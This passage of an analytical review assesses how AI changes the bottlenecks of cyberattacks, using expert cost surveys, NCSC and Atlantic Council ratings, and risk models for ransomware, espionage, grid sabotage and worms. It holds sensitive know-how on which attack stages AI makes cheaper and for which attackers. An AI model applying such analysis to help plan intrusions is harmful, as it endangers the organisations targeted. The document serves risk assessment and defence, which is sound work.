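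Smeets thinks zero-days matter less than their reputation suggests. He cites Jason Healey of Columbia University, who estimated that the US government was probably keeping dozens of them in 2015 and 2016, rather than hundreds or thousands. He also quotes Rob Joyce, then head of the hacking division at the US National Security Agency (NSA), who said that persistence and focus would get an attacker into any large network without them. States often use flaws that the manufacturer already knows about. Manufacturers of industrial control systems took 150 days on average to produce a fix, and owners could take a long time to install it. Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence, used a known flaw when it cut off electricity in Ukraine in December 2016.

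Studying an unfamiliar system and writing code to exploit it can still take months. Maschmeyer makes this point, citing *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study of zero-days by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart. That delay could well be what limits a state attacking a hardened target with no easier way in, but Joyce's remark suggests that it is seldom the limit in an ordinary corporate network.

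Maschmeyer's own explanation for why states find these operations hard is a three-way trade-off. The attackers have to find a weakness in a system that someone else designed, exploit it unnoticed, gain control unnoticed, and keep control until they have produced the effect they want. These demands restrict three things:

- Speed: the time from the start of an operation until it has an effect.
- Intensity: how severe the effect is on each target, and how many targets it reaches.
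- Control: the attackers' hold over the compromised system and over the consequences of the attack.

When attackers improve their speed, intensity or control, the other two tend to get worse. Attackers who hurry have less time to study the system, so they are more likely to make mistakes and give themselves away. If they spread to more machines, more victims may notice them. Careful preparation can lower both risks, but it may take years, as it did with Stuxnet. Maschmeyer concludes that attackers can maximise at most two of the three, and that only exceptionally skilled and lucky ones escape the trade-off.

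Sandworm gave up control in 2017, when it released a destructive program called NotPetya through Ukrainian accounting software. NotPetya spread around the world and did billions of dollars of damage, some of it to Russian organisations.

Maschmeyer tested the theory on five major disruptive operations that Russia carried out against Ukraine in the conflict that began in 2013. He chose a case where the trade-off should have mattered least. The two countries have similar languages, Russia had spies inside Ukrainian institutions, much of Ukraine's industry used Russian technology, and Sandworm had seven years to improve. He interviewed 23 people in Ukraine and used leaked emails and forensic reports. He found that the operations were still of limited use to Russia.

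Healey (2022) objected that this verdict ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that states can use cyber operations in many contexts, but that the operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. The finding is also hard to apply to limiting stages, because Maschmeyer measures usefulness by Russia's political goals and the balance of power, and an attack can pass every technical stage without changing either. He also leaves out espionage, so the trade-off may hinder an intelligence service much less if it only wants to read a target's mail.

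Some of the difficulty is political. Smeets told Hear This Idea that the German and Dutch cyber commands need a mandate from parliament before they can attack anything, and may not operate in peacetime. This makes it hard to recruit, train and keep good people. Russian units have had years of practice in real attacks, while some units in NATO countries have never carried one out and can practise only on a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks safely.

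An article in War on the Rocks argues that US Cyber Command was often held back by a structure inherited from the NSA, an intelligence agency used to working over months and years, rather than by a lack of skill or technology.

Legal limits can also make the technical work harder. American University's *No Shortcuts*, a review of Smeets's book of that name, explains that states under tighter constraints tend to choose operations against one specific target, which require detailed knowledge of the system, custom-made tools and great care to avoid harming anyone else. Smeets compares untargeted and targeted operations to two ways of stealing a handbag. A thief with a hammer can take one from any parked car on a dark street, but taking one from a particular car while someone is driving it at two in the afternoon requires a whole organisation.

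States that are willing to break the rules still face technical limits. Russia has been willing to break international law and has had more practice than almost anyone, but it still failed in an attempt to cut off power in Ukraine after the 2022 invasion. Knowledge of the target and time to prepare were probably the main limits on every state's ability to carry out precise sabotage at a chosen time. The most capable states were more likely held back from crude, widespread disruption mainly by their own restraint. The United States planned a broad attack on Iranian infrastructure, codenamed Nitro Zeus, in case nuclear negotiations failed, but never carried it out. It is not publicly known how well it would have worked.

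### Attacks missing from the record

Nearly all of this evidence comes from attacks that somebody noticed and described, which can make the wrong stage look like the limiting one. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on a group of companies, and 900 fail at entry, leaving no trace except a blocked email. Of the 100 attackers who get in, defenders stop 60 as they move through the network, and 40 reach their goal. A researcher with reports on only those 100 would conclude that moving through the network was the main obstacle, because 60 percent failed there, even though 90 percent of all attempts had failed at entry.

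Existing reports tend to exaggerate skill. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, observe that organisations describe almost every cybercrime as sophisticated, including very ordinary ones, because of the incentives they face. A company looks less careless if its attacker was highly skilled. Anyone who relies on such statements will overestimate how much skill criminals needed, and therefore how much a tool that supplied the skill would have helped them.

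Successful espionage may never become public, and secrecy hides many failures too. Even people with access to classified information can disagree about whether an operation worked. Ash Carter, a former US defence secretary, thought the cyber operations against the Islamic State were not very effective, while some of the generals involved thought they worked very well. The amount of published information also changes for reasons unrelated to the attacks. According to Smeets, the Ukrainian government and large technology companies shared much more about Russian operations early in the war than they did later, so a fall in reported attacks does not necessarily mean that Russia carried out fewer.

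Valeriano is more hopeful. He points out that even espionage breaches often become public, and he expects that researchers can build comprehensive databases of them. Such databases would still leave out attempts that failed at entry, which are probably the great majority of novices' attempts.

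## Expert estimates of what each stage costs and who gains from AI

Records of past attacks rarely include the resources each stage took, so some researchers have asked experts to estimate them. The most detailed survey, by Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind, looked for bottlenecks in thirteen of the most damaging attacks since 2010, but it did not separate novices, criminals and states. In early 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, grouped attackers by skill and judged which groups AI would help at which stages.

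### What it would cost to repeat thirteen large attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues chose attacks that caused, or could have caused, catastrophic loss of life, serious economic damage or the theft of state secrets. The attacks include Stuxnet, WannaCry, NotPetya, the Equifax breach, a 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service, and SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign in which intruders hid their code in a company's software updates.

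Ten offensive security experts from Google each assessed two of the attacks. For each of Lockheed Martin's seven stages, they read a detailed description of what the attackers did and achieved, then estimated how many days of work and how much direct spending a Google security expert of median skill would need to do the same without AI. They gave ranges and rated their own confidence. Seven attacks had two estimators, who could revise their figures after reading each other's reasoning. The other six had one estimator and anonymous comments from a second expert.

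The team converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000 and defined a bottleneck as any stage that made up at least 10 percent of an attack's cost. The last column of the table is calculated from the average shares.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost | If this stage were free, the attack would be cheaper by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
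| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 | 1.56 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 | 1.24 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 | 1.21 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 | 1.11 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 | 1.09 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 | 1.07 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 | 1.03 |

The seven shares are almost certainly averages over all thirteen attacks, because they add up to about 100 percent. Rodriguez and colleagues write that they averaged over the attacks in which a stage was a bottleneck, but then every share would be at least 10 percent, the minimum for a bottleneck, and four are lower.

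The 10 percent threshold is low, because if an attack's cost were spread evenly over seven stages, each would account for 14 percent and all seven would count as bottlenecks. According to the experts' figures, the thirteen attacks had 34 bottlenecks, an average of about 2.6 per attack. The bottlenecks were spread more evenly over the stages in the large data breaches than in other attacks.

SolarWinds accounts for most of the money in the last stage, actions on objectives. Without it, the stage's average cost falls from $525,000 to $16,500 and its share from 17.6 to 11 percent. If the dollar averages also cover all thirteen attacks, the experts must have put this stage of SolarWinds at about $6.6 million, or 97 percent of what the whole operation would cost. The stage was probably so expensive because thousands of organisations installed the infected update, and the intruders then had to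 work through their chosen victims one at a time.

### The "cost collapse" argument

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of advanced AI in hacking is that it will drastically reduce the money, time or skill needed for the most demanding stages of an attack. Complex attacks have been limited to well-funded groups because they require finding software flaws, writing exploits and deceiving people convincingly. If AI does that work cheaply, others can attempt them.

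To track the change, the team proposes a "basket" of typical attacks, like the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. The team drew it up partly from 12,000 records of attempts to misuse AI. Researchers would test each new AI model on the bottleneck stages and estimate how much cheaper it makes the attacks in the basket. The model the team tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, seemed to offer attackers mainly speed and scale.

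The survey's own figures limit how much one cheap stage can do. The costs of the stages add up, whereas their probabilities of success multiply. If a stage takes a share s of the total and AI cuts the cost of that stage to a fraction f of what it was, the attack costs

1 − s + s × f

of its former price. With free weaponization, f is 0 and the attack still costs 64 percent as much as before, which makes it about 1.6 times cheaper. Free weaponization and free reconnaissance together would make it 2.2 times cheaper. A tenfold saving requires removing 90 percent of the cost, and on the average shares that means making the five most expensive stages free.

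An individual attack can differ greatly from the average. SolarWinds, for example, would have cost about one-thirtieth as much if its last stage had cost nothing. Averaging the shares also gives a cheap attack the same weight as an expensive one. Weaponization accounts for well over half of the total dollar cost of the attacks other than SolarWinds, which suggests that it made up a larger share of the cost in the more expensive attacks.

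Even so, most of these attacks would remain beyond a lone attacker's means if weaponization were free. Excluding SolarWinds, they cost about $340,000 on average, or eight months of one expert's time at the assumed salary. Removing the cost of weaponization would cut that to about five months if weaponization makes up its average share of the total, and to about three months if it makes up two-thirds. At RAND's OC2 level, which covers lone professionals, one person has several weeks.

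The saving is even smaller for attackers who reuse their tools. Suppose a criminal group spends $36,000 on a tool and $64,000 on the rest of each attack. If it uses the tool on ten victims, the tool costs $3,600 per victim, and getting it for free would cut the group's total costs by about 5 percent.

A sharp fall in the cost of an attack is therefore plausible only if AI makes several stages cheaper at once, or supplies something the attacker could not otherwise get at an affordable price. The survey has no figures on the second case because its hypothetical Google expert can already complete every stage. It also leaves out the risk of failure, which can be high even at a cheap stage.

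### Why one skill level is not enough

All the estimates assume the same attacker, so we can't tell from them which stage limits which tier. Suppose the Google expert needs 100 days for an attack, including 36 for weaponization and 5 for spreading through the victim's network. A state that already owns suitable tools might need only 2 days for weaponization, which would be 3 percent of its total time if the other stages took as long as they did for the expert. On the same assumption, a novice might need 250 days to spread through the network, if they managed it at all, which would be 72 percent of their total time.

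Rodriguez and colleagues asked their experts for the minimum effort a sophisticated adversary might need at each stage. The answers could have formed a second tier of estimates, but the team published only one set of averages. Lockheed Martin's stages also don't list lateral movement separately, so the survey has no separate estimate for it.

Repeating an attack is also much easier than inventing it. The experts knew from the descriptions which weaknesses existed, which plan had worked and what the result would be. The original attackers had to find all this out, and their costs included dead ends. This difference probably lowers the cost estimates most for reconnaissance and weaponization, which involve most of the searching.

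Stuxnet gives some idea of the size of the error. The experts' estimates for the twelve attacks other than SolarWinds total about $4 million, so they can't have put Stuxnet above that. Even the lower of the two earlier estimates of its development cost was around $10 million. The experts may have been too optimistic, but their estimates also didn't have to cover spies or the work of discovering how the centrifuges operated.

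The thirteen attacks are also unusual because states carried out most of them and the team picked them for their impact. Most successful attacks reported to the NCSC in the year to August 2026 used known flaws in internet-facing systems, stolen passwords or deception, according to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026), an article on the technology news site The Next Web. Someone who logs in with a stolen password needs little or no weaponization, so 36 percent is probably much too high for everyday crime.

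### Who the NCSC and the Atlantic Council expected to gain

The NCSC is part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ and uses both classified and public information. In January 2024 it published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which rates how much AI would improve attackers' capabilities over the next two years. The report sorts attackers into three groups: the most capable states; other capable states, organised criminals and companies that sell to states; and less-skilled criminals, hackers-for-hire and activists. The middle group includes both ransomware gangs and intelligence services, which makes it harder to compare criminals with states.

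A month later the Atlantic Council published its own matrix in *Hacking with AI*. For each phase of an attack, Hamin and Scott (2024) asked whether current AI made sophisticated attackers more capable and whether it let unsophisticated ones take part or do more. They relied mainly on published research and accounts.

In the table, the three columns marked "UK" show the NCSC's ratings, and the two marked "US" show Hamin and Scott's answers. The NCSC's scale rises from "minimal uplift" to "moderate uplift", then "uplift", then "significant uplift", so "uplift" alone means more than "moderate uplift".

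| Stage | UK: top states | UK: middle group | UK: less skilled | US: sophisticated | US: unsophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift | Maybe | Yes |
| Deceiving people | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base | Yes | Yes |
| Malware and exploits (UK); finding flaws (US) | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base | No, but likely to improve | No |
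| Lateral movement (US: also gaining privileges) | Minimal | Minimal | None | No | Maybe, if reliable enough |
| Taking data out (UK); impact (US) | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift | No | Maybe, if reliable enough |
| Evading defences | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | No, but likely to improve | No |

Both expected AI to help most with deceiving people, and to help novices more than experts with reconnaissance. Hamin and Scott reasoned that experts already have good tools for gathering information. They also pointed out that two studies had found AI-written phishing emails less effective than ones by skilled humans, although fake audio and video could still help experts.

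The NCSC expected lateral movement to keep depending on human expertise, so any small gain from AI would go to people who already had some skill. But Hamin and Scott thought novices might gain more, because AI could write working commands for them.

Hamin and Scott had tested this in June 2023 with four people, three of whom had never written code. The participants played online hacking games with either ChatGPT or Google Search. ChatGPT helped them produce working commands faster, but it also gave them wrong answers that were hard for them to spot. The experiment illustrates the problem but can't measure it, because it had only four players and used a model from 2023.

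The other large difference concerns stolen data. The NCSC expected all three groups to benefit because AI can summarise large amounts of text and pick out what is valuable. This could matter more to an intelligence service than to a ransomware gang, since finding the right documents is one of the few things an intelligence service can't buy. AI might also have made the SolarWinds attack much cheaper, if searching victims' data accounted for a large part of its last stage.

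The NCSC's ratings for malware are hard to reconcile with its text. In the table, it rates the uplift in tools as moderate for the least skilled attackers, higher than for the middle group, but in the text it expects any limited gain to go to attackers who are already capable. Perhaps the NCSC meant that novices would buy AI-built tools from more skilled criminals, which it also predicted. Hamin and Scott noted that the public version did not explain its reasoning in detail, so outsiders can't easily check.

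Neither set of ratings directly identifies the limiting stage, because an attacker who gains a lot at one stage may still be stopped at another. In the earlier worked example, raising the novice's chance of getting in from 20 to 90 percent left the whole attack with less than a 1 percent chance of success, because the novice still could not move around inside. Under the NCSC's 2024 ratings, novices would likewise break into many more accounts without completing many more intrusions. They could still sell the access, and the NCSC expected easier access to add to the ransomware threat.

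### How the forecasts turned out

In May 2025 the NCSC published a second assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The first had focused on deception, but in the second the NCSC expected the most important development to be AI that helps attackers find and exploit software flaws. The NCSC uses "highly likely" to mean a probability of 80 to 90 percent and "unlikely" to mean 25 to 35 percent, so an event it called unlikely can happen without discrediting the forecast.

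Events in 2026 showed that the change of emphasis was right. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser on its own, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in a speech that by November large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel had fixed more than a thousand in a month (reported in Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Hamin and Scott had also identified finding flaws as an area where AI was likely to improve, with a high impact if it did.

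The NCSC was less accurate about where the capability would come from. In 2024 it thought that AI would need good exploit data to produce malware that evades security filters, and that only the most capable states might have enough. It did warn that a breakthrough in AI would upset its assumptions. In 2025 it still expected only those states to use AI to its full potential in advanced operations in the near term. But Mythos is a general-purpose model from a private company. A May 2026 commentary from RUSI, a London defence think tank, mentions similar systems from OpenAI and the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group, and predicts that the capability will spread.

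The low ratings for lateral movement are also out of date. In July, Defense One (2026) reported research by the security company Check Point that found attackers had now used AI in some form at every stage of an attack. Over the previous year, AI systems had helped hackers move through victims' networks, sometimes carrying out thousands of commands with less human direction than researchers had seen before. The NCSC's rating ran only to January 2026, so it may have been roughly right for much of its term. Attackers' use of AI doesn't show how much they gained from it, since some could have done the same work by hand.

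In both assessments the NCSC expected AI to make existing methods faster and more common, and to produce few new kinds of attack. That forecast has held up best. In November 2026 Horne attributed the growing risk to old weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit on a huge scale. CSIS likewise considers faster versions of familiar attacks a more urgent problem than autonomous ones. According to Constantin, 88 percent of incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's review began through a public-facing application, phishing, a valid account or a remote service.

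The predicted increase in the number of attacks took longer to appear. When the NCSC published its annual review on 3 November, experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC said AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Both statements can be true, because an attacker can use AI without exploiting a newly discovered flaw.

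Many of the attackers in that rise used AI hacking software designed for security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC had predicted in 2025 that skilled criminals would use commercial testing tools for attacks. It found that these tools gave a typical attacker nothing new, although they made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This is evidence of volume uplift for people who could already attack. It doesn't show how much a complete beginner gains, since a beginner may have had no practical use for the same tools before AI could operate them.

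One prediction is still undecided. In 2025 the NCSC judged the "development" of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely by 2027. A Check Point executive told reporters in July 2026 that the attacks the company had observed were not yet fully autonomous. But by December an AI model had broken into a hardened British test network on every run. That result counts against the forecast only if "development" includes attacks on test networks as well as on real victims.

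The NCSC has since extended its forecasts to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, published in November 2026. In that year's annual review, the agency says it is highly likely that by 2028 criminals will have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in their operations. It also expects defenders to keep a structural advantage because they own the systems and can change them, but only if they invest in using that advantage. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* adds that the NCSC thinks attackers will probably be using AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale.

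These forecasts may age quickly too. The NCSC's assessment of the threat to 2027 dates from May 2025. On 1 December the agency published a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It now considers any organisation's risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, according to *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, an article by the British security company fromIT.

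## Risk models of ransomware, espionage, grid attacks and worms

The NCSC and the Atlantic Council described AI's help in words such as "moderate". Such descriptions aren't enough to determine whether moderate help for thousands of criminals does more damage than great help for a handful of spies. The damage also depends on how many attackers there are, how often they try and how much the victim loses in each successful attack. Some researchers have therefore built risk models, which estimate these quantities separately and combine them into an expected loss. The most detailed are nine models that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025.

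### Nine attacks, from phishing to espionage

For each type of attack, the expected harm in a year is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is itself the product of a separate probability for each ATT&CK tactic the attack needs. Modest changes compound, so if AI raised each of the model's four factors by 20 percent, expected harm would roughly double.

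Each model combines an attacker, a target and a method:

| Scenario | Level | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | OC1 | Small and medium firms, regional banks | Deceive staff by email and redirect an invoice payment |
| Data breach | OC2 | Smaller organisations with sensitive data | Log in with bought passwords, steal data, demand money |
| Access broker | OC2 | Small and medium firms | Steal passwords through phishing and sell them |
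| Denial of service | OC3 | Banks, retailers, telecoms companies | Flood services with traffic, sometimes for ransom |
| Ransomware, small firm | OC3 | 75 to 250 employees | Exploit a public-facing application, steal and lock data |
| Ransomware, large firm | OC3 | Hundreds to a few thousand employees | The same |
| Sabotage, small utility | OC4 | Regional electricity company | Cross from the office network to the control equipment |
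| Sabotage, large utility | OC4 | Electricity company serving several states | The same |
| Espionage | OC5 | Government, defence, communications | Steal data with malware that keeps changing its form |

The researchers favoured attacks that had been common in the past, dropped unrealistic combinations, and kept only attacks in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. The AI of the time raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, but because the scenarios were selected this way, the result is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general.

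The researchers first estimated every factor for attackers without useful AI, mostly from statistics for the previous two or three years. They then linked each factor to one of two benchmarks, or standard tests of AI ability. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws that companies had paid outsiders to report. An expert might have to estimate how likely a criminal group would be to run its code successfully inside a small firm if its AI could solve puzzles up to a certain difficulty.

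The models cover two levels of AI capability. "State of the art" refers to AI as of October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 percent of the tasks in Cybench and an OpenAI agent solved 12.5 percent of those in BountyBench. "Saturated" refers to an AI that can solve every task in both benchmarks. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had ruled out Cybench as a risk indicator because the best score had reached about 93 percent. For factors that depend on Cybench, the saturated estimates are now closer to the AI that attackers might use.

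Phishing had the largest increase in expected harm at the October 2025 level, but neither benchmark tests how well an AI deceives people. So the estimate depends on a guess about how well a model that solves hacking puzzles would write a fraudulent email. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this gap and hope to fill it with better tests.

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, divide AI's effect on phishing into more realistic messages, better targeting, automated infrastructure and greater volume. They also consider AI tools that block phishing. They propose connecting such variables in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each variable depends on the ones that feed into it, so new evidence about one changes the estimates for others. The evidence can come from benchmarks,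 testers who try to misuse a model, and observed attacks.

Murray and colleagues use the same kind of network, but they assume that defenders do not respond to AI. This assumption probably matters a good deal for phishing, because email providers can filter messages for millions of people at once. The Berkeley group offers its case study as a demonstration of the method and doesn't set a threshold for unacceptable risk.

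### Nine human experts and five simulated ones

The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. They estimated only one scenario, ransomware against a small firm. It had ten uncertain factors, each estimated at five levels of AI ability, so every expert had to give 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons, discuss them with the others, and then do it again.

For the other eight scenarios, the team simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds and having it answer as each of them. One human expert then checked all the answers for implausible values. Every comparison between tiers in the study therefore depends on estimates by a language model.

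The team also ran the simulated experts on the small-firm scenario to compare them with the humans. The simulated experts' probabilities for the attack stages were within 6 percent of the human figures on average and never more than 15 percent away. Their estimates for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were as much as 70 percent lower. Because these differences multiplied, the increase in expected harm that the humans predicted was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' figure.

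That comparison is encouraging for a study of attack stages, since the simulated experts did best on questions about them. But an average error of 6 percent matters if the effect of AI is small. If AI raises the probability of one stage from 0.60 to 0.66, a gain of 10 percent, an error of 6 percent could easily change which stage appears to gain most.

The human answers had problems too. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the same expert's figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. Another expert gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

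### Where the uplift appeared

Murray and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint gain fairly, to divide the credit for the higher chance of success among the tactics. When the tactics' probabilities are multiplied together, each tactic's credit is proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which AI multiplies its probability. If AI raises one tactic's probability from 0.5 to 0.75 (a factor of 1.5) and another's from 0.8 to 0.9 (a factor of 1.125), they receive about 77 and 23 percent of the credit.

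Execution, impact, initial access, lateral movement and privilege escalation received more credit than the other tactics. The researchers single out only the first three in their summary. The ranking varied by scenario. Initial access was among the most important tactics in many scenarios at the October 2025 level, but in others its probability fell.

The probabilities for the small-firm ransomware scenario suggest a less interesting reason for this list. Anterola and colleagues reprint these probabilities, which appear to describe attackers without AI. The last column is calculated from them.

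| Tactic | Probability of success | Most that perfect AI help could multiply overall success by |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Initial access | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| Lateral movement | 0.65 | 1.54 |
| Privilege escalation | 0.70 | 1.43 |
| Impact | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Exfiltration | 0.85 | 1.18 |
| Collection | 0.90 | 1.11 |

The top five tactics in this table received the most credit across the study. Exfiltration and collection could not have received any, because the researchers stopped asking about a tactic once it reached 85 percent, and both did. The researchers also set reconnaissance and resource development to 100 percent in some models, reasoning that an attack can't begin without them, and counted any improvement there as a better chance at later stages.

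The list therefore mainly shows where attackers had room to improve. That is still useful, because AI can't help much at a stage that already nearly always works. But the list doesn't show that AI is especially good at execution, or that it does nothing for reconnaissance.

AI increased harm mainly by bringing in more attackers in some of the nine scenarios, and by raising their chance of success or the damage they did in others. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts reasoned that making more attempts would increase a group's risk of attracting the police, and that the group might lack the infrastructure for them. The need to avoid arrest, which ATT&CK leaves out, therefore limits how often criminals attack in these scenarios.

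### Tiers and targets

The uplift from AI did not clearly rise or fall with the attacker's level. With the AI of October 2025, the OC2 data thieves made many more attacks but were no more likely to succeed in each one, perhaps because they start with a working password. The OC1 fraudsters made more attacks and were also more likely to succeed in each one.

The target and the method change along with the tier, and the only OC5 scenario is espionage, so these results are not evidence that AI helps every tier about equally. If AI helped spies less than fraudsters, these models could not show whether the cause was the spies' skill, their better-defended targets or the kind of attack.

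Two pairs of scenarios avoid part of this problem by holding the attacker and method constant and changing only the size of the target. Murray and colleagues wanted to know whether AI would let attackers take on larger victims. In the ransomware scenarios, it mostly did not. More groups attacked small firms and they succeeded much more often, while attacks on large firms increased only modestly. In the sabotage scenarios, the number of attackers targeting large utilities grew faster than the number targeting small ones, but successful attacks on large utilities still increased less.

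The ransomware result fits the idea that AI first removes limits at poorly defended organisations. But humans estimated the small-firm half of the pair, while simulated experts, who tended to give lower figures, estimated the other half. If the researchers used the human figures for the small firms, part of the difference could come from who made the estimates.

### Why AI appeared to reduce espionage

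At the October 2025 level, AI reduced the expected harm from OC5 espionage and from ransomware against large firms. For espionage, all four factors fell: the number of spies, the number of attempts they made, their chance of success and the damage.

Part of the explanation is that the simulated experts thought the tools of the time would get in the way of very skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them. This concern has some basis, since one careless command can expose an operation that took years to prepare. But a capable state can test a tool and stop using it if it doesn't help, and the simulated experts conceded that such an attacker could keep these problems small. Small reductions still compound, so if each of the four factors falls by 10 percent, expected harm falls by about a third.

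The rest is probably an artefact of how the estimates turn into averages. Suppose the damage from a successful theft is most likely to be $10 million, but could be as little as $1 million or as much as $100 million. The curve that the researchers fit to quantities of this kind has an average of

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

which gives $23.5 million. Now suppose a simulated expert considers the same theft with AI, still thinks $10 million most likely, but gives a range of only $5 million to $15 million. The average drops to $10 million. Expected damage has fallen by more than half although nobody predicted less damage. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts did often give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, and that this lowered the averages most where the baseline was very lopsided.

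The fall is therefore poor evidence that AI holds states back. It may be slightly better evidence that the AI of 2025 offered them little, which would agree with the NCSC's low ratings for the most capable states at several stages. Even that evidence is out of date. In the model of sabotage at a large utility, the simulated experts assumed that then-current AI could not help much with sophisticated exploits. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos about six months after the researchers' cutoff for state-of-the-art AI.

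### Two figures for one attack

The 0.084 estimate for taking over a company's network, a seventh of Mythos Preview's test result of 0.60, is the product of the ransomware probabilities in the table. To show how much the estimate depends on these borrowed figures, Anterola and colleagues varied the probabilities of the two stages that had held AI models back on the simulated network. With lateral movement between 0.50 and 0.80 and exfiltration between 0.70 and 0.95, the product stayed between about 0.05 and 0.12. Even if both stages always succeeded, it would reach only 0.15.

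The ransomware model and the test also differ on which stages are difficult. According to the researchers, AI helped the ransomware attackers most with initial access and execution, whereas lateral movement and exfiltration were the bottlenecks on the simulated network. Applying the stage probabilities from one kind of attack to another can therefore identify the wrong limiting stage, whether or not the overall probability is right.

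Some of the gap may not be an error. The ransomware probabilities appear to describe criminals without AI. If so, 0.084 is the estimated success rate of people attacking real firms, while 0.60 is the success rate of an AI attacking an undefended test network. The difference would then combine the help that AI gives, the ease of the test and the errors in the seven guesses, and nobody has separated the three.

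Elsewhere in their paper, Anterola and colleagues estimate that such an attack has a 0.50 chance of success without AI. AI at Mythos's level multiplies a criminal group's chance of success by only 1.2 from that baseline, but by seven from a baseline of 0.084. A reader could therefore cite the paper to argue either that AI changes little for capable criminals or that it greatly increases what they can do.

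The choice of figure has less effect on the total. Using 0.60 for the capable criminals' share, the researchers estimate that offering a model like Mythos Preview to the public through the developer's own servers would add $67.9 billion a year to global cybercrime losses. With 0.084, the total would be about $52 billion. The total changes so little because about 73 percent of the added harm comes from phishing, email fraud and other high-volume crime by less capable attackers.

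That share doesn't show that the lower tiers gain most from AI, however. The group started with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year and divided it among ten kinds of attack, and they call the dominance of the lower tiers a modelling choice. They also assume that AI gives defenders no help, although they think defensive AI is most mature against these common attacks.

### Asking for the total instead

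Some critics think experts should estimate the damage directly, mainly because multiplying estimates for each stage leaves out how people react. If an attack becomes more profitable, many more criminals will try it. If losses grow, companies will spend more on defence, and the easiest victims will eventually run out. An expert can allow for these reactions when estimating total damage, but not when estimating the probability of lateral movement.

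A second argument is that experts may agree fairly well about each stage and still disagree strongly about the total. In that case they disagree about how the stages fit together. The researchers made that choice for them, and the final figure doesn't show this disagreement.

The usual defense of estimating risk stage by stage is that people find narrow questions easier to answer, and that two experts who give different totals may have been imagining different attacks. A total also doesn't show which stage limits the attacker, so anyone who wants to know where AI removes a limit has to ask about stages in some form, even if the total calculated from the answers is unreliable.

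Halstead and Righetti (2026), of the non-profit research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), used both methods in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. They studied worms, which are programs that spread from one computer to the next by themselves, focusing on those that destroy or lock data on a large scale. They estimate that the two best-known cases, WannaCry and NotPetya, did about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively.

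They considered attackers at all five of RAND's levels and used their survey to estimate how many there are:

| Highest level the attacker can reach | Examples | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists | About 1 million |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| OC3 | Well-known criminal groups | 100 to 1,000 |
| OC4 | States such as North Korea and Iran | 10 to 50 |
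| OC5 | The United States, China, Russia | About 5 |

They concluded that developing a rare and very powerful kind of exploit is the single narrow step that holds most of these attackers back. They and most of the experts they consulted judged this step much harder than the other work, in many cases at least ten times harder.

A 2017 leak of exploits developed by the NSA provides some evidence of what attackers do with ready-made exploits. WannaCry and NotPetya both used them within three months. But state hackers carried out both attacks, so they are weaker evidence of what a beginner could have done.

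The evidence that less skilled people would want to launch such attacks is older. Between 1998 and 2005 individual hackers regularly released worms, some of which infected tens of millions of machines. Better security then made this much harder, and states have carried out the recent major attacks. Lack of ability therefore seems to limit novices and many criminals, while the strongest states can launch a destructive worm if they want to.

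### What the worm estimates add up to

Halstead and Righetti asked what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of individual professional hackers to develop such an exploit with three months of full-time work. Based on their estimate of the number of these hackers, that would be 2,500 to 25,000 people, compared with a few dozen capable states.

In their risk model, the chance of an attack from each class of attacker is

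p = capability × willingness

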